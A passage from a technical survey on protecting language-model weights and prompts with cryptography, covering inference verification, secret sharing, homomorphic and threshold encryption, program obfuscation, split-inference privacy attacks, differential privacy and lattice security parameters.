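Token-DiFR requires the checker to have the weights, the prompt, the seed and a trusted copy of the software. A hospital could use it with an open model, but if the weights were secret, the hospital would need an auditor whom the owner trusts with the weights and the hospital trusts with the record. The test also needs examples of honest runs to set its threshold. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the standard version failed to detect when the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, was changed from 1.0 to 1.1. The test averages over many tokens, so it could also miss a host that cheats on only a few answers.

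Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations instead of tokens and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. It doesn't need a shared seed, but it can't detect a host that writes any text it likes, runs the correct model over that text and sends the matching activations. Those activations would show only that the model had processed the text, not that it had generated it. A host trying to save money with a cheaper model would gain little from this, because it would still have to run the correct model.

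### From the right model to a good one

Even a full proof does not show that the committed weights belong to a safe, accurate or well-trained model. The hospital needs separate evidence of the model's quality, and the commitment can link that evidence to the model in use. To establish the link, the provider would have to prove that the same weights produced both the test results and the hospital's answers. Otherwise, it could show auditors an unbiased model and serve patients a biased one.

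ZkAudit extends this idea to training. The provider commits to both the training data and the weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request further proofs about the data or the weights without seeing either. But training involves far more computation than inference, and proofs of training are still at an early stage.

Test results also cover only the cases tested. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can formally verify a simple rule-based program against its specification, but cannot yet do so for a language model with 13 billion weights.

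## Keeping weights from the host and splitting the keys

A host can prove which committed weights it used, but it needs those weights in readable form to make the proof. The company that owns the hospital's summarizing model might rent machines from a host it doesn't trust with the weights. In that case, the company can split the weights among several hosts that it assumes will not collude, or encrypt them and have one host compute on the ciphertexts.

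### Weights as secret shares

PUMA, Dong and colleagues' three-server system described earlier, keeps both the weights and the prompt in shares, and each server holds two 64-bit shares of every number. The intermediate values stay in shares too, and the servers send the shares of the answer only to the client. The model's owner can go offline after handing out the shares of the weights.

Two 64-bit shares take up 16 bytes, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary 16-bit weight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore grows from 14 gigabytes to 112 gigabytes on each server, or 336 gigabytes in total. For each multiplication, a server computes three products of shares instead of one ordinary product. It can add up the products for each entry of the result before sending anything, so the traffic depends on the size of the result, not the number of weights.

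Hidden weights also complicate the first step of inference, turning tokens into vectors. In Themis, the client looks up the vectors for its own tokens, so it needs a copy of the embedding table, which is part of the model. PUMA's servers compare the secret-shared token number with every entry in the vocabulary. This gives them shares of a one-hot vector, which they multiply by the secret-shared table. The extra work grows with the length of the prompt. On the smallest GPT-2 with 32 tokens, PUMA used about a quarter less traffic than MPCFormer, which has the client build the one-hot vector. With 64 tokens, PUMA used 7% more than MPCFormer.

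Any two of the three servers can pool their shares to recover the weights, the prompt and the answer, even if the owner runs the third. In a two-server protocol, the owner could protect itself from the host by keeping one share, but it would have to do half of the computation it wanted to outsource.

### Weights as ciphertexts

Encrypting the weights requires only one host but much more storage. In CKKS, a ciphertext of about 25 megabytes holds 32,768 numbers, which would take 64 kilobytes as 16-bit weights. A model with 7 billion weights would therefore fill about 5.3 terabytes. Weights that the host uses only at low levels would need less storage.

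Some hosts already accept part of this growth with readable weights. *AEGIS* (2026) describes encoding the weights as polynomials in advance, which cut one matrix product in BERT from 354 to 270 seconds. An encoded weight vector is one polynomial and an encrypted one is two, so encryption then only doubles the storage. But a host short of memory can keep readable weights in compact form and encode them when needed, which it cannot do with encrypted weights.

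To multiply a ciphertext by an unencrypted weight vector, the host multiplies two pairs of polynomials. If the weights are encrypted too, it multiplies four pairs and then has to relinearize the result. The owner can arrange the diagonals of a matrix before encrypting them, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix still needs only 126 rotations, but all 4,096 multiplications become products of two ciphertexts.

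Packing can increase storage further. In *Felid*, the fine-tuning system described earlier, the host multiplies encrypted inputs by an encrypted matrix in the classification layer. For a batch of b examples, an n × n weight matrix takes up bn²/N ciphertexts with N slots each. A 768 × 768 matrix would fill 18 ciphertexts of 32,768 slots for one example and 288 for a batch of 16.

*fhe-llm-demo*, a small open-source project, encrypts both the question and the weights. Its model uses vectors of 16 numbers, has a vocabulary of 65 tokens and has memorized the answers to 20 questions. Given the question "what do cows drink", it returned "milk" after 50 seconds on a remote server. The model produces the whole answer in one pass, so it avoids the problem of choosing tokens one by one.

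The client in this project encrypts the weights itself and holds the only secret key, so it must also own the model. With separate parties, a client with the key could decrypt the weights if it obtained the ciphertexts from the host, and an owner with the key could decrypt the client's prompts.

| | Shares on three hosts | Ciphertexts on one host |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for 7 billion weights | 112 GB per host, 336 GB in total | About 5.3 TB |
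| Added computation | Three products of shares per host for each multiplication, plus messages | Four polynomial products instead of two, plus relinearization |
| Who can read the answer | The client, or any two hosts that collude | Whoever holds the secret key |

### Decryption by owner and client together

Threshold homomorphic encryption divides the secret key so that several parties must take part in decryption. The earlier example, with the modulus 97 and a scale of 10, produced the ciphertext (18, 24) and 32, which encrypts 5 under the key (3, 5). Suppose the owner holds (40, 61) and the client holds (60, 41). These add up to (3, 5) modulo 97. They decrypt the answer as follows:

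1. The host sends the ciphertext to both.
2. The owner computes 18·40 + 24·61 = 2,184, which is 50 modulo 97. It adds a small random error, say 1, and sends 51 to the client.
3. The client computes 18·60 + 24·41 = 2,064, which is 27 modulo 97. It subtracts both numbers from 32, which gives −46, or 51 modulo 97. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 5.

The client does not share its 27, so the owner cannot read the answer. Without the added error, the owner's number would give an exact equation for its part of the key, and two such equations would usually be enough to solve for both entries. In real systems, the added error must be much larger than the error already in the ciphertext, because the existing error may contain information about the weights. This requires a larger modulus and slows the whole computation.

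Nobody has to hold the full key during key generation either. Each party can pick its own secret and publish its part of a joint public key. The parties also have to make the evaluation keys together, because relinearization requires an encryption of the square of the joint secret.

A joint key ties the encrypted weights to one client, so the owner would have to encrypt terabytes of weights again for every new client. Multi-key homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the owner encrypt the weights once under its own key. Each client encrypts its prompt under its own key, and the host combines the two. The result has a separate random part for each key, so ciphertexts grow with the number of keys, and the owner and client must both help remove these parts. Relinearization must also handle products of every pair of secret keys.

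With either method, the owner has to be online for every answer and cannot tell what it is helping to decrypt. A host that conspires with a client can submit an encrypted weight in place of an encrypted answer, which lets the client read the weight. The owner must either get a proof that the ciphertext came from the agreed computation or assume that the host follows the protocol.

### A model that no participant holds in full

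Another approach needs much less computation and gives each participant a few layers in readable form. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for models that many strangers train and serve together. Their company, Pluralis Research, wants contributors to earn money from the finished model, which would be impossible if any of them could take a full copy.

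The model is split into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and several participants hold copies of each stage. An attacker could repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. To keep stages collected at different times from working together, neighboring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, for a combined factor of 30. If the first stage doubles its weight and the second halves its own, they hold 12 and 2.5, and the product is still 30. After two more changes, by factors of 4 and 0.5, they hold 24 and 1.25. An attacker who combines the 12 from after the first change with the 1.25 from after the third gets 15 instead of 30.

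In the real system, the factors are random invertible matrices, and participants are supposed to delete them after use. A participant still learns the latest matrix when it receives its weights, so it can connect two consecutive periods. Newcomers therefore have to wait two periods before joining.

In tests with two models of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 changes raised perplexity by less than 0.01. With a change every 30 seconds, inference took about 3% longer and used 10% more GPU memory. Training took 1.6% longer, but it needs an optimizer such as Muon. Adam does not work because it stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to transform them.

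The security depends heavily on how much of the network the attacker controls. Because weights from three consecutive periods can be made compatible, the chance of collecting all S stages within such a window is about

(1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ)ˢ,

where p is the attacker's share of the machines and R is the number of copies of each stage. With 1% of the machines, 20 stages and 10 copies, the chance is about two in a million over a million periods, or nearly a year. With 100 copies, it is 37% in every window, so the attacker would soon succeed. Both cases fall within the ranges that Long and colleagues consider, although they warn that R must stay small. The formula also leaves out the waiting period, which makes the attack harder.

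An attacker with a full set of incompatible weights could try to repair them by further training. For a model with 1 billion weights, the repair took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch to the same perplexity, and about 80% for a stricter target. An attacker could also compute the missing matrix if the same values passed between two stages in both periods. Long and colleagues propose checking whether a participant's outputs look unusual, to detect attempts to force such a repeat.

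All of this is weaker than secret sharing, where a server learns nothing about a weight from its shares. The method assumes that most participants are honest and delete the matrices. It also doesn't hide the prompt, because participants can read the values that pass through their stages. Long and colleagues tested the method only in simulations on single machines. They acknowledge that, because nobody can inspect the full model, the method could help people run harmful services that outsiders can't examine or shut down.

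### Splitting the key to stored weights

A model's owner also has to protect stored copies of the model. Ordinary encryption can do this with a 32-byte key, so the owner can split the key instead of the weights.

For this it can use Shamir's polynomial scheme from 1979, described earlier, with the secret as the polynomial's value at zero. To split the secret 42 so that any two of three people can recover it, the owner picks a random slope, say 17, and computes f(x) = 42 + 17x modulo 101. The shares are f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. The first and third holders recover the secret from

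(3·59 − 93) / 2 = 84 / 2 = 42.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because each possible secret has exactly one slope that would produce that share. The owner can require t holders instead of two by using a polynomial of degree t − 1.

If the holders bring their shares together on one machine, an intruder there can steal the key. Threshold decryption avoids this. Suppose that decrypting a file requires the product of the key and a public number, say 10. The first holder computes 59·10, which is 85 modulo 101, and the third computes 93·10, which is 21. Combining these as before gives (3·85 − 21)/2 = 117, or 16 modulo 101. This equals 42·10, but nobody has reconstructed the key, 42. In this simplified version, anyone could divide 85 by 10 to find the first share. Real schemes prevent this by putting the shares in exponents, which are hard to recover, or by adding errors as in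 the joint decryption above.

In practice, a threshold scheme would decrypt only a short file key, since ordinary encryption is far faster for the weights. The machine that loads the model receives this file key in readable form, while the long-term key stays split.

Verifiable secret sharing lets holders detect bad shares. The owner publishes g⁴² and g¹⁷, where g is a public number from a group in which exponents are hard to recover. The third holder, whose share is 93, checks that g⁹³ equals g⁴² · (g¹⁷)³, which holds because 42 + 3·17 = 93. The same check exposes a holder who later submits a false share.

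Shares can also leak one at a time over several years, so the holders refresh them by adding a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0, such as 30x. The shares become 89, 35 and 82, which still encode 42. A thief who combines the old first share, 59, with the new third share, 82, gets 98 instead of 42. Each holder contributes part of the random polynomial so that nobody knows all of it. The holders must also delete the old shares, including any backups.

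### Theft against loss

A higher threshold makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose there are five holders, and each share has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost, all independently:

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
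| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

In practice, failures are rarely independent. If all five holders use the same software or answer to the same administrator, one attack may compromise them all. A list of controls from RAND, an American research organization, recommends both encrypting weights and backing them up regularly. But a backup encrypted under the same key cannot be decrypted once too many shares are lost. An owner who could not afford to train the model again might therefore choose a lower threshold than one who could.

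Split custody protects stored weights against someone who copies the disks, and it stops a single insider from releasing the key. It doesn't stop a group of insiders large enough to meet the threshold. It also doesn't protect the weights once a machine has decrypted them into memory, so it cannot by itself protect an owner who runs the model on an untrusted host. The key holders can demand evidence about the machine's hardware and software before they release the key, but that protection comes from trusted hardware. Someone may also be able to copy a model's behavior through ordinary queries, without the key.

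### What laboratories and standards ask for

In a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND argued that an attacker who stole a model's weights could misuse the model almost without restraint. Anthropic has recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems and that staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a business reason. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls introduced with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The controls also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They primarily target sophisticated non-state attackers.

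*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, addresses attacks by the most capable states. It calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on the most capable models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of five internal clearances. The draft gives the limits of private background checks as a reason. It is not legally binding.

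The draft allows organizations to enforce this rule either by splitting cryptographic keys or with software that waits for several approvals. Approval software may have access to the whole key, so an intruder who takes over the software could skip the approvals. If the key is split, the intruder still needs enough shares to use it. Thiergart and colleagues also note that data must be unencrypted during computation and ask for tamper protection on the chips where this happens.

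The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the storage of unreleased models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, prevent unauthorized copying to devices they don't manage, and protect the weights in transit and in storage.

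## Program obfuscation and cheaper disguises

Split keys protect a model only until a machine loads it. Program obfuscation aims to protect the weights even while someone else runs them. The owner distributes the model as a scrambled program. Anyone can run it on ordinary text and read the answer, but the scrambled code should reveal no more about the weights than queries to the model would. A hospital could then summarize records on its own computers without sending them to the model's owner, and the weights would stay secret.

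Even with a perfect method, the owner would lose some control. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, notes that obfuscation cannot prevent people from copying a program. The owner therefore could not count or log queries, or withdraw the model. Unlimited queries may also reveal a lot. If a model computes 3x + 2, the inputs 0 and 1 give 2 and 5, which is enough to work out both weights. Publishing those weights would reveal no more than the queries do, so it would count as perfect obfuscation.

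### A program that recognizes its own code

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this aim for every program. Their counterexample contains two secret numbers, say 58 and 7, and accepts two kinds of input:

- Given a number, it returns 7 if the number is 58, and 0 otherwise.
- Given a program, it runs that program on 58 and returns 1 if the result is 7, and 0 otherwise.

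If the secrets are long random numbers, any feasible number of queries will almost certainly return only 0. Someone who holds the scrambled code can feed it to itself and get 1, because it still turns 58 into 7, and so learns something that queries would not reveal. With a small change, the program outputs its secrets instead of 1. Circuits of fixed size need a longer argument, because a circuit cannot take its own full description as input. In that version, the program outputs 58 in encrypted form and lets the holder evaluate the scrambled circuit on it gate by gate.

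One such program is enough to rule out a universal method. But Llama-3-8B has no hidden mode for testing other programs, so the proof leaves open whether an owner could obfuscate that network. Cryptographers can obfuscate some narrow kinds of program. *Lockable Obfuscation* (2022) covers programs that release a message only when a computation hits a secret "lock" value, and proves security assuming only that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. The method relies on the lock being unguessable, so that nearly every user sees only rejections, whereas a language model gives an informative answer to every prompt.

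### Indistinguishability obfuscation

After 2001, researchers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It requires that for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input,

iO(C₀) ≈ iO(C₁),

where ≈ again means that no efficient test can tell the two apart. For example, nobody could tell whether an obfuscated doubling program came from x + x or from 2x.

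Under this definition, iO must hide the original order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer, because reordering them along with their weights leaves the model's answers unchanged. It need not hide the weights themselves, since an obfuscator that rewrote all equivalent programs as the same, perfectly readable program would satisfy the definition.

iO does have one reassuring property. Suppose some equivalent program P′ hides the weights well. If the owner pads the model to the size of P′ and obfuscates it, the result looks the same as iO(P′), which anyone could compute from P′. The obfuscated model therefore reveals no more than P′ does. But this helps only if such a P′ exists, and nobody has shown that for a language model.

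After many proposed constructions had failed, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) presented one that rests on four well-studied assumptions. They are LWE; learning parity with noise, a relative of LWE that works with bits; a Diffie–Hellman assumption of the kind long used in public-key cryptography; and the existence of a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. A large quantum computer would break the Diffie–Hellman assumption. *Factoring and Pairings Are Not Necessary for IO* (2022) replaces all four with a single LWE-based assumption that may withstand quantum attacks but is stronger than the one behind ordinary bootstrapping.

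These constructions are far too slow to run. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, says a run would take longer than the universe will last. He puts the running time above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security parameter, which is more than 10²⁰ steps for λ = 100.

### Diamond iO

Converting functional encryption to iO takes much of this time. In functional encryption, each key is for one function F and lets its holder learn F(x) from an encrypted x, but nothing else about x. The usual conversion runs the encryption algorithm inside the decryption algorithm, once for every bit of input.

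*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces this nesting with a chain of matrix products. In a toy version with numbers in place of matrices, the obfuscator prepares the pairs (2, 3), (5, 7) and (11, 13), one for each of three input bits. A 0 selects the first number in its pair and a 1 selects the second, so the input 101 gives the key 3 × 5 × 13 = 195. The six numbers give a different key for each of the eight possible inputs. In the real scheme, LWE-style errors hide the factors. The user then evaluates the hidden program homomorphically and can decrypt the result only after running exactly the prescribed circuit.

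Suegami and colleagues estimate that their conversion is at least 2¹¹⁸ times as fast as the earlier one. The new conversion takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time, so nearly all the remaining computation is in the functional encryption. Buterin still calls the whole scheme infeasible.

Its security also rests on newer assumptions. "All-product LWE" is the assumption that the masked values for all possible inputs look random together, even though their keys share factors. Suegami and colleagues explain why a known attack on similar schemes fails here. However, Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, listed a reduction from a better-understood problem as an open question. "Evasive LWE" is roughly the assumption that the published matrices don't help an attacker if everything an honest user computes with them already looks random. Two groups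 published attacks on versions of this assumption in 2025, and Suegami proposed two ways to avoid them. The security proof also treats an ordinary hash function as an idealized one.

The experiments so far are tiny. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a podcast newsletter, obfuscating a circuit with four input bits, which a table of 16 answers could replace, can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The 2025 implementation also hid only a built-in key, not the whole circuit, and Suegami warned that its parameters might be too optimistic. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of the Ethereum Foundation group behind the project, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026, while a 128-token prompt for Llama-3-8B takes about 2,176 bits.

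### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a logical formula whose clauses each have three terms. It stated that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation. OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length k. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

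2^O(n log log n / √log n).

None of the assumptions behind iO follows from the hypothesis, so disproving the hypothesis does not automatically disprove any of them. The pseudorandom generator in Jain and colleagues' construction is the most directly affected. Each of its output bits depends on a fixed number of seed bits, so recovering an n-bit seed is a SAT problem with n variables and short clauses. The new algorithm therefore disproves any claim that such generators resist attacks for 2^(cn) steps.

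Jain and colleagues need only sub-exponential security, or resistance to attacks that take 2^(n^δ) steps for some δ that may be well below 1. The new algorithm takes longer than that for every δ below 1. Translating LWE into a formula also adds many variables for the arithmetic. Computational Complexity notes that similar growth keeps the algorithm from solving other well-known problems, such as Subset Sum, any faster.

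The result also has no effect at practical sizes. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Obfuscating only the decryption key

An owner may not need to obfuscate the whole model. Suegami and Bottazzi, in *MachinaIO*, describe a design from 2013 in which homomorphic encryption does the main computation and obfuscation protects only the key. For a language model it would work like this:

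1. The owner publishes the encrypted weights and a small obfuscated program that contains the decryption key.
2. The user runs the model on the encrypted weights and makes a proof that the encrypted result came from the agreed computation.
3. The small program checks the proof and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid.

Unlike in the joint decryption described earlier, the owner could stay offline, and a user who submitted an encrypted weight instead of an answer would have no valid proof.

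The obfuscated part stays small however large the model is, but it still can't be built in practice, because suitable proofs exceed 10 kilobytes (about 80,000 bits) and the 2025 implementation accepted only a few bits of input. The user would also have to compute on terabytes of encrypted weights and prove that computation. According to PSE, the team began a series of articles in May 2026 on decryption keys for homomorphic encryption that are tied to one circuit. Jain, Jin and colleagues note in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that the size of an obfuscated program can already depend on the length of the input instead of the running time.

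### Sending hidden states instead of text

Because the cryptographic methods are so demanding, some systems disguise the prompt instead. In split inference, the client runs the first few layers of the model and sends the resulting vectors, called hidden states, to the host, which runs the remaining layers at nearly normal speed. Proponents claim that this protects the prompt because each layer mixes the words further, until nobody can recover the text.

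Anyone with the model's weights can work back by trial and error. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "fever", "cough" and "rash", with the values 2, 3 and 5, and each hidden state is the token's value plus half the previous state. The prompt "rash, fever" then gives the states 5 and 4.5. The attacker recovers it one token at a time:

1. The first state must be 2, 3 or 5. It is 5, so the first token is "rash".
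2. The second state must be 2 + 2.5, 3 + 2.5 or 5 + 2.5. It is 4.5, so the second token is "fever".

This works because a token's state in such models depends only on that token and earlier ones. For 128 tokens and Llama-3-8B's vocabulary, the attacker needs at most 16.4 million trials rather than 128,256¹²⁸. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, using a language model to try likely tokens first, and recovers prompts from several openly published models almost perfectly.

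In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) used optimization to recover an input from its hidden states, adjusting a guess until its states matched. They also trained a second model to translate hidden states into text, and showed that an attacker can use a public model's weights against a private model derived from it. From a middle layer of Llama-3, they recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. None of the four defenses they tested fully prevented recovery.

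*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou and colleagues, 2025) explains why depth doesn't help. For any two different prompts, a model with random initial weights has zero probability of producing identical final states, and ordinary training preserves this property. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. Hidden states are insecure because an attacker can check one token at a time, and the paper gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text this way. Having a distinct state for each prompt would not by itself make a disguise insecure, since encryption also maps different messages to different ciphertexts.

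### Permutations and rotations

Some hybrid systems protect the matrix products with secret sharing, then reveal the intermediate values in shuffled order so that one party can quickly compute the activation functions. The order doesn't matter because an activation function is applied to each number separately. The designers argue that nobody could guess the shuffle, because 4,096 numbers have more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible orders.

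The attacker can identify the token without guessing the permutation. If the state (0.8, −1.2, 0.3) arrives as (0.3, 0.8, −1.2), the attacker sorts it, sorts the state for each candidate token, and compares the results. Shuffling the tokens as well helps little, since the attacker can test each candidate against every vector received. Thomas and colleagues adapted their attack to permuted states and again recovered prompts almost perfectly. The designers had based their security arguments on the number of possible permutations, without considering that a permutation leaves the values in a state unchanged.

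A secret rotation changes the numbers in a state but preserves lengths and angles. If (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), its length is still 5, so an attacker can rule out a candidate such as (1, 2). Angles to tokens already recovered narrow the choice further. If the client reuses the rotation, an attacker with enough known pairs of original and rotated states can solve for it. The host also needs a rotated weight matrix WRᵀ to compute on rotated states, so if the original W is openly published, the host can usually calculate R. Systems that disguise weights outside a secure enclave face related attacks.

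### Noise and what it can guarantee

Random noise makes exact matching impossible, but an attacker can still choose the nearest candidate, and the many entries of a hidden state make this easier. Suppose two candidate states differ by 1 in each of 4,096 entries, and the client adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each entry. One entry alone is almost useless for telling the candidates apart, but all the entries together separate them by √4,096 / 10 = 6.4 standard deviations, so the best test picks the wrong one only about once in 1,450 attempts. More noise would hide the token better but would damage the model's answer.

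Noise guarantees a degree of privacy when the client adds enough of it to satisfy differential privacy, which Apple's landmark search also uses. A change in the private data can then change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, and this limit holds whatever the attacker's method or computing power.

A simple way to get it is to replace each token at random before sending the prompt. The client keeps the true token with a certain probability and otherwise picks another from a list:

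| ε per token | Largest change in probability | True token kept, list of 128,256 | True token kept, list of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 0.002% | 23% |
| 5 | 148-fold | 0.12% | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026-fold | 15% | 99.96% |

If replacement words can come from the full vocabulary, a meaningful privacy guarantee makes the text unusable. Limiting them to a list of ten similar words preserves more of the text, but the guarantee then covers only the choice among those ten. Privacy losses also add up across tokens, as they do over repeated searches. With ε = 1 for each of 128 tokens, the total can reach 128, which provides practically no protection.

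### Security without a reduction

Permutation schemes and split inference usually lack a reduction, a proof that any successful attack would also solve a well-studied problem. With an LWE-based scheme, anyone who can tell two encrypted prompts apart can also solve LWE, which many researchers have tried and failed to do efficiently. Without a reduction, the evidence for security is mostly that the attacks tried so far have failed. A host could also store disguised prompts and read them years later with a better attack. A reduction guarantees security only if its assumption holds, and Diamond iO's relies on all-product LWE, which researchers have had little time to attack.

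Designers have responded to the attacks in two ways. Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several servers so that none receives enough neighboring states to reconstruct the text. Cascade is much faster than multiparty computation, but it assumes that the servers don't collude, and the evidence for its security is statistical arguments and tests instead of a reduction. VeilTune, the 2026 fine-tuning system described earlier, keeps the split but protects the data that crosses it with secret shares. This restores the cryptographic guarantee but also brings back the heavy traffic.

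### Hiding a request among decoys

Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SharedRequest*, leave the model unchanged and hide each request in a crowd. They divide a prompt into a general instruction, such as a request for restaurant recommendations, and private details, such as the country. The request then passes through an intermediary called the noise sampler:

1. The user encrypts the private details for the model's provider and lists plausible alternatives for each.
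2. The sampler groups requests that share an instruction, adds decoys and sends the shuffled set to the provider.
3. The provider answers every prompt and masks each answer with random numbers that only it and the user can generate.
4. The sampler passes the masked answers back, and the user removes the mask.

Three private details with five options each give 125 possible combinations, but 26 random draws are enough to include every option with 95% probability, according to Mai and colleagues' formula. The sampler discards implausible combinations because the provider could easily recognize them as decoys. Batching users who have the same instruction lets them share decoys, which makes queries up to 5.6 times cheaper. Mai and colleagues report answers over 20% more useful than those from earlier methods that add noise to each prompt separately.

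Mai and colleagues guarantee a relaxed form of differential privacy that covers only changes to the chosen details within the list of plausible alternatives. The guarantee also assumes that the provider and the sampler follow the protocol and don't collude, although Mai and colleagues describe an extension that uses more servers to handle stronger attackers. The provider still receives every genuine prompt in readable form. This may be acceptable for a question with one sensitive word, but a patient's record is almost entirely private details, and the provider could recognize a rare combination of them among any number of decoys.

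## Security parameters, standards and attacks on implementations

A proof that links an encryption scheme to learning with errors does not show how long an attack would take. An attacker could find the toy key (3, 5) used earlier by trying all 9,409 pairs of numbers modulo 97. In a real system, the difficulty of an attack depends on the dimension (the number of entries in the key), the modulus, the size of the errors, and how the client draws the key. Designers usually aim for a security level of 128 bits, which means the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

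### Dimension, modulus and error

A larger dimension gives the attacker more unknowns to solve for. A larger modulus makes the attack easier if the errors stay the same size, because an error of 3 blurs an equation modulo 97 but hardly affects one modulo a 1,500-bit number. Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, give the longest safe modulus, in bits, for keys whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability:

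| Dimension N | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 106 | 73 | 56 |
| 16,384 | 430 | 297 | 230 |
| 65,536 | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

The security level is roughly proportional to N divided by the length of the modulus. More levels between bootstraps therefore require a larger N, and each doubling of N more than doubles the time per operation. The modulus must also include an extra factor for key switching. One of the guidelines' bootstrapping examples, with N = 65,536, uses 1,691 of the 1,747 bits available.

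With TFHE, designers usually fix the modulus at 32 or 64 bits and adjust the size of the errors. For a 64-bit modulus and keys of zeros and ones, a dimension of 1,024 requires errors of about 2⁴⁰, while a dimension of 2,048 requires only about 2¹⁴.

### How the Lattice Estimator works

These figures are based on known attacks, because nobody can prove that the best possible attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The Lattice Estimator, an open-source program, calculates how many steps each major attack would take for a given set of parameters. The attack that takes the fewest steps determines the security level.

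Most of these attacks use lattice reduction, which searches for short vectors in a lattice built from the public equations. In a primal attack, the lattice is built so that an unusually short vector reveals the errors, and Gaussian elimination then gives the key.

A dual attack combines equations so that the key cancels out. Suppose the key is the single number 3, and two equations modulo 97 have the random parts 40 and 57 and the results 24 and 75. Since 40 + 57 is 0 modulo 97, adding the equations removes the key and leaves the sum of the two errors, which is 24 + 75 = 99, or 2 modulo 97. Random results would rarely add up to such a small number, so the attacker can tell that these are encryptions.

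Hybrid attacks guess part of the key and apply one of these methods to the rest. Walter, in *Estimating the Security of Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, shows how much this matters for sparse keys, in which most entries are zero. The table gives the estimator's results in bits:

| Attack | N = 1,024, 25-bit modulus | N = 4,096, 82-bit modulus |
|---|---|---|
| Primal, shortest vector | 131.9 | 169.0 |
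| Primal, decoding | 129.6 | 168.3 |
| Dual | 145.8 | 175.0 |
| Primal with guessing | 110.0 | 114.7 |
| Dual with guessing | 124.5 | 113.7 |

A designer who ignored guessing would overestimate the first set by about 20 bits and the second by about 55.

The estimates also depend on the assumed cost of lattice reduction, which researchers disagree about. Bossuat and colleagues use the program's default, although other researchers have criticized its dual attack. The program omits several attacks on sparse keys, so the guidelines give no parameters for such keys.

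### Why designers use sparse keys

During CKKS bootstrapping, the host has to remove an unknown multiple of the old modulus. In the earlier toy ciphertext, which decrypted to −142 = 52 − 2 × 97, this multiple is −2 × 97. Sparse keys limit its size because fewer nonzero entries in the key mean that fewer terms add up.

For a key with h entries of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, the typical multiple is about √(h/12). An ordinary key with N = 65,536 has about 43,700 nonzero entries, so the typical multiple is about 60, and the guidelines' examples allow for multiples up to 512. A sparse key with 64 nonzero entries would have a similar margin with a limit of about 20. The polynomial that removes the multiple then has to cover a range one twenty-sixth as wide. Each doubling of the range takes roughly one more level, so the sparse key saves four or five levels.

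Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, note that some proposed schemes use keys with only 64 nonzero entries out of 16,384. An attacker can also guess that a chosen quarter of the positions in such a key are all zero, which has a probability of about (3/4)⁶⁴, or one in 100 million. If the guess is right, the attacker can drop those positions and solve a problem with three quarters of the dimension. By the rough proportion above, a 128-bit problem becomes a 96-bit one. Trying 100 million guesses adds about 27 bits, for a total of 123. Real hybrid attacks save more by reusing the lattice reduction from one guess to the next. The same guess is useless against an ordinary key, because the chance that a quarter of the positions are all zero is one in 3⁴⁰⁹⁶.

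### The attacks of 2026

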